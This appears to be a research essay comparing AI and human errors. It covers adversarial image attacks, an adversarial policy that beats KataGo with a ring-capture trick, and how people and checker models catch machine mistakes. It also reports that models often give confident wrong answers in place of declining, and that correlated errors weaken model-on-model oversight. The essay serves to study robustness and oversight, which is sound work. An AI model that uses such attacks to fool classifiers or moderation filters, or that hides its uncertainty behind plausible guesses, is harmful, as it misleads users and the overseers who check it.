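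This search is an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class *t*, called the target, and minimises −log P(t | x + δ) to make that class as probable as possible. Targeted attacks have made a network label a subway train "milk can" and a daisy "jaguar". These cases show which errors an attacker can induce, but because the attacker chose the labels, they don't show how far a network's errors typically are from the correct answer.

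### Where the errors land when the attacker doesn't choose

In a famous adversarial example, a network labelled a panda "gibbon", which is also a mammal. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that such near misses are common. They took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, altered each one to fool one network, and showed the altered version to the others. The other networks rarely gave the class the attack had aimed for, but often gave some other wrong answer.

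About 71% of those wrong answers were among the five classes the network had ranked highest for the original photograph. They also tended to be in the same branch of the ImageNet hierarchy. The last column below shows how often this would happen if the network picked a wrong class at random.

| Original photograph | ImageNet classes in the group | Wrong answers within the group | Expected at random |
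|---|---|---|---|
| Any organism | 410 | 90.0% | 41% |
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 2% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1% |

Most of these errors would look plausible to a person. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as a successful attack. Errors on artificial objects stayed within the same group less often than errors on organisms did.

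The changes to the photographs were easy to see, since ε was 38, nearly five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The figures also describe networks that the attack wasn't optimised against, and a direct attack could produce a different pattern. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report the height of the lowest common ancestor or the networks' errors on unaltered photographs, so it isn't clear whether the attack makes errors more distant.

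### Images that show nothing

An attack can also start from random noise and adjust it until a network confidently labels it "cat". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used this method to study the set of all images to which a network gives more than a 90% probability of being a cat. They wanted to know in how many independent ways the images in this set can vary. One of their measures is

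dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. Three directions with a variance of 1 each give 9/3 = 3. If one of them has a variance of 100 instead, the result is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along that direction.

Photographs of any one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 on this measure. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to the class have a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. These images therefore spread through almost the whole space of images, so any given picture is close to one of them. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to full. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512.

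CLIP, trained on images with captions, had the same problem. The set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had at least as many dimensions as the set it matched to a string of random letters, and samples from both looked like noise.

The comparison with human vision is inexact, because Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of photographs, not of everything that people would recognise, and they tested no people. For example, a person still recognises a cat under faint noise, which can vary in all 3,072 numbers. But people would almost certainly not call the noise images cats.

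The distance between such an error and the intended answer is harder to measure. If the image shows nothing, there is no correct class to compare with "cat". The right answer would be "none of these", which most image classifiers can't give. Such errors seem absurd partly because the network has to choose a class, a problem that also affects experiments with people.

### Showing the images to people

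Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks also affect people. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. 38 people saw the photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of distracting patterns. The participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

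The changes were fairly large (ε = 32), so people might have made more errors only because the images were worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern distorted the image by the same amount but had almost no effect on networks. People made more errors with the original pattern than with the flipped one. In the cat and dog images, for example, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives error rates for what appears to be the same experiment, with an average increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval).

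In another condition, neither of the two answers offered was correct. People might see an aeroplane that Elsayed and colleagues had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They picked the class targeted by the alteration more often than chance, which blurring or damage to the image wouldn't explain.

With unlimited time, the altered photographs generally didn't fool people. Even then, Veerabadran and colleagues found a small difference for cats and dogs. People made errors on 13.5% of altered images and 8.9% of controls, but this may be because the changes hid parts of the animal.

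Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead tested whether people could guess the network's wrong answer. In eight experiments, 1,800 people saw images such as a golden blob that a network called a bagel. When they chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

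*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows that the second figure does not indicate strong agreement. Someone choosing at random among 48 labels for each of 48 images would match the network about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people choosing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this experiment matched the network on even half of the images.

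Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network agreed. They also ran new experiments with ten of the images.

| Labels that people could choose from | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
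| The network's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% |
| The network's label and three that also suited the image | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows use the same images, so the drop comes from the alternative labels. The network classified one image, a bright orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" is easy to guess among random labels because of the colour, but much harder when the other options are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People could see some of the features the network used, but those features didn't lead them to one answer.

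Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye, and someone could presumably make agreement as low as they like by searching hard enough for tempting alternatives. The study's other results don't depend on this choice. When the researchers generated new images that looked like television static and asked people to match them to a class, agreement was at chance.

Zhou and Firestone also acknowledge that people probably didn't recognise the objects. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier's output can't show that difference. They doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, even when choosing between only two options.

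### What forced choice can and can't detect

Veerabadran and colleagues used forced choice to detect much weaker effects. In three experiments with about 390 people each, they showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as people wanted. In one experiment, people might see two copies of an omelette, one altered to push the networks' classification towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, on other trials, more like a truck.

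People's answers shifted in the same direction as the networks', even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The effect on people was small at that level. They chose the answer the attack favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not been optimised against.

Forced choice can reveal a slight preference between two answers that almost nobody would give freely, so a result like this doesn't mean that 2% of people mistake an omelette for a cat. Suppose people free to give any answer would say "omelette" 99.9% of the time, "cat" 0.06% and "truck" 0.04%. If they must choose between "cat" and "truck", and choose in the same proportions, they will say "cat" 60% of the time. Forced choice also fixes in advance how far an error can be from the intended answer, since someone who can only answer "cat" or "dog" can't call a dog a toaster.

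These experiments therefore show that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same patterns, but not that people would make the networks' errors. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this directly and found that people who classified single images made relatively few errors, even with changes of up to 16 levels.

The shared sensitivity may depend on the type of model. People compared images altered to fool a vision transformer with images altered to fool a convolutional network, and they more often chose the first kind as looking like the class the attacker intended. The changes made to fool the transformer tended to follow the edges of objects, which people also rely on.

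### Larger models and tougher training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks this way on CIFAR-10, varying their size and the amount and quality of the data. Their best network classified 93.68% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 73.71% under a standard set of four attacks. Networks trained without this defence get close to 100% on ordinary images and often close to 0% under attack, so accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

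To predict the effect of scale, they fitted the loss to a formula which, for training data of perfect quality, is

loss = A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup> + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Getting there would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of the time.

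The remaining 10% was largely due to a fault in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these 727, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal. The network therefore shared roughly 280 errors with people, about a tenth of its total.

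For these images, the original label is no longer a fair target. If the human raters got right everything that the network did, they would have averaged about 90% across all the attacked images. There were only three raters, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people find some hard to recognise even before an attack. Still, the result suggests that as a network becomes more robust, an attacker has to change what the image shows, and the remaining errors become easier for people to understand.

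Salvatore and colleagues found a similar trend across 18 networks. The set of images that a network confidently assigned to a class had fewer dimensions in the more robust networks. A few samples from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer instead of noise. But even for these networks, the average dimension was about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

Without adversarial training, scale helps less reliably. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after they were altered. This share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models also tended to be trained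 on more data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. By the paper's formula, moving from the smallest dataset to the largest, which has about 18,000 times as many images, lowers the share only from about 36% to 23%.

Many of the alterations in that study were ordinary distortions or coloured shapes laid over the picture, so they are closer to the distorted images in the earlier comparisons with people than to an attack optimised to find the worst case. Six people shown pictures covered by one of these patterns got more than 93% right at every strength of the pattern, while most of the models tested on it did much worse. The people had unlimited time and only ten classes to choose from. When Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a network on some of the patterns, it coped with new shapes but not with new colours.

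For models that combine vision and language, a larger language model may not improve robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues in which neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution improved it. The study tested open models that were small by current standards.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

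It is hard to compare people and models on images, because people see them through an eye with limited resolution. Go avoids this problem because both players see the same board, on which they place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

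Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. This is weak evidence of an absurd error, because the adversary won on a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. People usually agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring, and by that convention KataGo would have been ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. The results depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move, a form of reasoning effort:

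| Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None (KataGo plays on instinct) | 100% |
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The first two rows show results for the version with the early-ending trick blocked, and the last row shows results for the original. More reasoning reduced the losses but didn't come close to removing them.

The adversary loses even to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. KataGo's blunder loses a large part of the board, and many people would probably avoid it, since amateurs can handle the adversary's play.

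Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites a notice that describes KataGo as only "partially resistant" to the ring strategy after further training.

### Reasoning models and irrelevant text

Extra text can also disrupt a capable model even if it wasn't optimised against that model. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added irrelevant statements to mathematical word problems and tested six language models. On problems of the same length, the share of reasoning steps that Grok-3-Beta got right fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. The added statements reduced accuracy more on problems that needed more steps.

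A word problem might ask how many apples Anna has left if she starts with 12 and gives 5 to Ben, whose brother owns 3 bicycles. A model may add the bicycles and answer 10 instead of 7. That answer is off by only 3, but few adults would make that mistake in so short a problem.

People would probably make mistakes too if given fifteen irrelevant statements, and the study doesn't measure how many. It also doesn't report how far the wrong answers were from the correct ones. The models date from early 2025, and current models are much better at mathematics, so the size of the effect is likely out of date. KataGo is better evidence that a system can be far above human level on average and still fail where people don't.

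### How often such inputs turn up

The flipped patterns in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment suggest that adversarial inputs rarely occur by chance. The original patterns succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that the attack had not been optimised against. The same patterns upside down changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers. Ordinary camera noise is not tailored to a network's weaknesses, so it will rarely have the effect of an attack.

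Rare inputs can nevertheless be very close to ordinary ones. For example, a flat boundary might separate the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong. If adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's 3,072 values causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33σ from the original image. The total length of the noise is typically √3,072 × σ ≈ 55σ, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Even if the noise causes an error only once in a million times, the nearest error is still about 12 times closer. Testing with random noise would almost never find that error, but an attack that follows the gradient of the loss would find it directly.

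In Go, too, a deliberate search found a weakness that was unlikely to come up by chance. KataGo had played against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor without learning to avoid the ring, presumably because neither side had a reason to play such odd moves. After the adversary found the weakness, people could exploit it at will.

How much adversarial examples matter in ordinary use therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. For software that sorts holiday photographs, error rates on typical inputs are a better guide than adversarial examples, because nobody designs the photographs to fool it. But as Zimmerli and colleagues point out, people who want to get banned pictures past a moderation filter have a reason to search for ones it misses. They need to succeed only once, so the filter's error rate on typical inputs can be badly misleading.

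The comparison with people is also lopsided, because an attacker can search for a network's errors by calculating how each pixel affects its loss but can't run the same search on a human brain. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any human or machine classifier that makes some errors on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with enough time are more robust than networks or are just as vulnerable, but to changes that attacks on networks don't find.

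## How people judge and catch machine errors

People who check a system's ordinary work have to guess where it will fail, whereas an attacker can search for its weak points. They mostly base their guesses on the mistakes humans make. Schneier and Sanders mention that casinos rotate their dealers, because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and that hospital staff count surgical instruments.

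Checks like these often assume that errors fall mostly on hard or unfamiliar work, so a supervisor can skim the easy parts. They also assume that someone who does one task well will do similar tasks well, so a few samples are enough, and that people who are out of their depth usually show some doubt. Each assumption sometimes fails even for people. For example, skilled workers make slips in routine work.

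### Whether errors fall on hard questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested the first assumption on 32 models, up to GPT-4. The questions included sums, anagrams, geography and science. People estimated how likely an average person was to fail at each kind of question, which gave a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

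Models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people, so their errors tended to fall where people expect them. But the models also failed on very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, so easy questions presumably made up a larger share of its failures. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

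Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found no relationship between how hard people found 414 school mathematics problems and how well ChatGPT 3.5 did on them. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but did worse than people on the problems people found easy. Zhou and colleagues may have found a different result because their problems covered a wider range of difficulty, with sums alone running from one digit to a hundred.

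These models are old, but later ones also failed on easy questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked every apparent error that leading models made on a set of simple tests. Many turned out to be faults in the tests. Even with the faulty questions removed, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test. In the ARC puzzles, too, how hard people found a puzzle only weakly predicted whether reasoning models would fail it.

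By contrast, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy, with errors concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. A supervisor would probably check those questions first.

A subject is unfamiliar to a language model if it rarely appears in the model's training data, even if the person checking the work knows it well. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system for social science research in which people review the work at set points. The reviews improved reliability most on a historical dataset that has unusual conventions and that few publications discuss.

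What people find difficult may also be a poor guide to whether a model will understand a request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but a supervisor who checked only the difficult steps would miss that kind of error.

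### Whether one success predicts another

The second assumption can fail even when two tasks are nearly identical. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on all ten close variants of a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B's from 83.1% to 40%. If success on each variant were independent, the stricter scores would be about 66% and 16%. So success on one variant is some evidence of success on another, but for Qwen3-32B it was far from a guarantee.

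A model can give different results even when it repeats the same task. In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026), several models were flawless on one run and failed completely on another.

People nevertheless have to generalise from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how this can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user assumes that B can do all mathematics and gives it ten questions on each of the three subjects, and it gets 20 of the 30 right. B can answer everything A can, but a larger share of its answers to this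 user are wrong.

Vafa and colleagues studied these generalisations by asking people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showing them its answer to another question and letting them revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers looked for pairs that did and collected 18,972 examples. They used these to train a small language model to predict people's beliefs. It predicted a revision more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

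They then compared the predicted beliefs with the results of eight real models. Each question contributed

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the predicted belief that it would be right. A larger α puts more weight on misplaced trust. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

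With scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569, compared with 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379, compared with Alpaca's 0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

However, the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only one or two percentage points. With α = 99, the score is close to 1 minus people's average belief in the answers that the model got wrong. People were therefore predicted to think a wrong answer had a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model gave it. These results are stronger evidence that people's trust was badly placed with all eight models than that it was worse with the largest.

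### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people misjudge AI models because they assume whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. When participants in their experiment predicted ChatGPT's success on the mathematics problems, their estimates fell as the problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as their estimates for another person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Neither reaction was justified, because how hard these problems were for people didn't predict ChatGPT's success on them.

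In a second experiment, participants chose whether a person or the AI should do each of 60 tasks and saw the result each time. The researchers had selected easy tasks on which people succeeded 78% of the time and hard ones on which they succeeded 23%. The AI succeeded on 66% of each kind. Participants then assigned ten more tasks of each kind.

| Assignment | Expected successes, easy tasks | Expected successes, hard tasks | Total |
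|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy tasks, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Someone who thinks ability is general will give an AI the easy tasks as well after seeing it succeed on hard ones. Among participants who saw an AI with a name and a humanlike manner, 34% assigned it both. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share choosing the best assignment rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

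### Whether doubt shows

Older models often failed to answer questions they couldn't handle. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, wrong but plausible answers largely replaced these non-answers as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. The models also didn't decline to answer more often as questions got harder, except in a few cases.

The AA-Omniscience test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures the same tendency in current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

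wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The same rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 25, it gets about 15 wrong and leaves about 10 blank or partly answered. If the second gives wrong answers to only 4%, it gets one wrong and declines to answer most of the other 24. About one in six of the first model's full answers is then wrong, compared with one in 76 of the second's.

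How often models guess doesn't simply depend on their capability. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 79%. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with a guessing rate of only 8%. More reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce guessing either. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

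How developers test and train models matters too. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests encourage guessing when they reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. Rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

A supervisor can therefore rely on expressed doubt far more with some current models than with others. But the rate doesn't measure how far the wrong answers are from the intended answer, and the test has no human baseline.

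### How distance affects detection

An error's distance from the intended answer affects whether people notice it, but only if they check. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 absurd errors. The near misses fall where people expect trouble, so people check 90 of them, but they catch only half of those, or 45. The absurd errors fall mostly in routine work, so people check only 10 of them and catch all 10. If people checked everything, they would catch 50 near misses and all 100 absurd errors. Whether distant errors are safer or more dangerous than near misses therefore depends on where people check.

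The speech recognition model Whisper sometimes outputs sentences that nobody said during silent stretches of a recording. Someone who listened to one of those stretches would immediately notice the error, but few people would think to check the silence.

Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. This was rare only for easy sums and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, because these answers are simple to check. Most participants weren't experts. The researchers didn't sort wrong answers by distance from the intended answer, so their results don't show whether near misses were harder to catch.

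A large error is also no easier to catch if the checker can't tell that it is large. One geography question asked for the largest city less than 98 kilometres from Altea, in Spain. Valencia is only a few kilometres too far away, while Madrid is hundreds of kilometres too far. Someone who doesn't know the region would need a map to reject either, but could reject "cabbage" immediately because it isn't a city.

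Noticing a distant error can change how people treat the whole system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. In each mistake, Dewey answered the wrong question. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but the first is closer to what the person wanted. The researchers paired real mistakes that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable.

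About 450 people saw the chatbot's more reasonable mistakes, and another 450 saw its less reasonable ones. The less reasonable mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the less reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

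Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But distant errors can be informative about a system's other weaknesses. Among the 75 ImageNet models that Shi and colleagues studied, those that made more severe mistakes on ordinary photographs also did worse on sketches. Whether people should lose more trust after an absurd error depends on whether such errors predict other failures in the system they are using.

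### Making errors more humanlike

Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily than others. Zhou and colleagues propose including people's expectations of difficulty and their failures to spot errors in the training objective. They also want models to decline more of the questions they are likely to get wrong.

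If errors fell on the questions that people find hard, supervisors would know where to look for them. Declining to answer would also help, because a blank is easy to see. But making the wrong answers themselves more humanlike could make them harder to catch. It might also make people less wary, since in the Dewey experiment a reasonable mistake did less to warn people than an absurd one that was equally useless.

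The alternative is to change what people expect. Presenting the AI as a "black box" did this without changing the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest training users not to judge an AI by how hard a task is for humans.

### Checks designed for machines

Some checks work on machines because machines don't get tired or annoyed. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This should catch many errors that depend on wording, like those Qwen3-32B made on close variants of a prompt, but not errors that persist across wordings, like GPT-5.2's misreading of the drone diagram. Asking a model to double-check its work also helps somewhat, but the model may invent a plausible justification for its mistake.

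People can also check an AI system's work at the stages where errors would otherwise spread. In the social science system, human review sharply reduced critical failures, such as carrying a weak research design through to a finished paper, but didn't eliminate them. Many of the reviewed projects still lacked a credible basis for their causal claims.

### Correcting "non-human" errors

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, try to correct distant errors automatically. They leave an image classifier unchanged and add two small models that see only the probabilities it gives to each class:

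1. The first predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If it expects the answer to be right, the answer stands.
2. The second predicts whether the error is "human-like", such as one dog breed for another, or "non-human", such as a dog for a cat. A human-like error also stands.
3. If the second model predicts a non-human error, the system switches to the most probable class in the other broad category.

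Suppose the classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.40, "Persian cat" 0.35 and "Siamese cat" 0.25. If the added models flag "beagle" as a non-human error, the answer becomes "Persian cat".

The researchers tested this on pets, skin lesions and prostate tissue. In the two medical tests, a non-human error means confusing benign with malignant.

| Test | Non-human errors, before and after | Change | Benign called malignant | Malignant called benign |
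|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 → 1,702 | −7.7% | – | – |
| Skin lesions | 220 → 145 | −34.1% | 153 → 75 | 67 → 70 |
| Prostate tissue | 191 → 167 | −12.6% | 55 → 52 | 136 → 115 |

Overall accuracy rose in all three tests. But the largest improvement, on skin lesions, came entirely from fewer false alarms, while missed cancers rose by three. On prostate tissue, the system reduced missed cancers by 21. Both kinds of error count equally toward overall accuracy, although a missed cancer is usually much more harmful than a false alarm.

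A simpler classifier, trained only to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, was almost as accurate as the three-stage system (89.4% versus 90.4%).

The label "non-human" is also misleading, because Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates define it by category and didn't compare the errors with people's. They acknowledge that people may make some of these errors on skin lesions too. Their method reduces some errors that cross an important boundary, whether or not a person would have made them.

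### When different errors help

A model whose errors differ from people's can also be more useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 80% of cases. How often both are wrong depends on their error consistency (κ):

| κ | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Disagreements between a person and a model reveal most of the cases in which one of them is wrong, provided their errors are independent. If they always fail on the same cases, the model adds nothing. Making a model fail where people fail would make its errors easier to anticipate, but the person and the model would then catch fewer of each other's errors.

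In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors or models, and than groups of only doctors or only models. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

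In that study, a fixed procedure combined the diagnoses. When people have to weigh a model's advice themselves, they can lose the benefit. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which radiologists given high-quality AI predictions didn't become more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that a chatbot could help people with questions that neither could easily answer alone. But on one of its two tests, a set of exam questions, people working with the chatbot were much worse at judging whether they were right than people or models working alone. On the other, a timed reading test, they were better at this than people without help.

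## When models check other models

People can't check everything that AI models produce, so developers often have one language model check another's work. A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in some work. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, so 10 errors in 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, 100 get through, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

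both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two checkers above, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 lets 3.7% of errors through.

Checkers' accuracy can matter more than their independence. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of errors that both checkers miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate with ρ still at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%.

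### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured misclassification agreement, without the correction for chance, in two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
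|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

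Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency (κ), but it compares the answers themselves and uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their observed agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. To calculate chance agreement, Goel and colleagues assume that each model gives the correct option the same probability on every question, equal to the average it gives correct options, and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones.

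"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The similarity of the models' mistakes, measured by CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

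Some of the rise could come from models becoming more confident, because CAPA depends on confidence. Suppose two identical models give the correct option a 70% probability on every four-option question, and each wrong option 10%. Their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.52, so their CAPA is 0. If two identical models instead always put 100% on a single option, right or wrong, their CAPA is 1. But confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues' measure ignores probabilities.

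### Model judges

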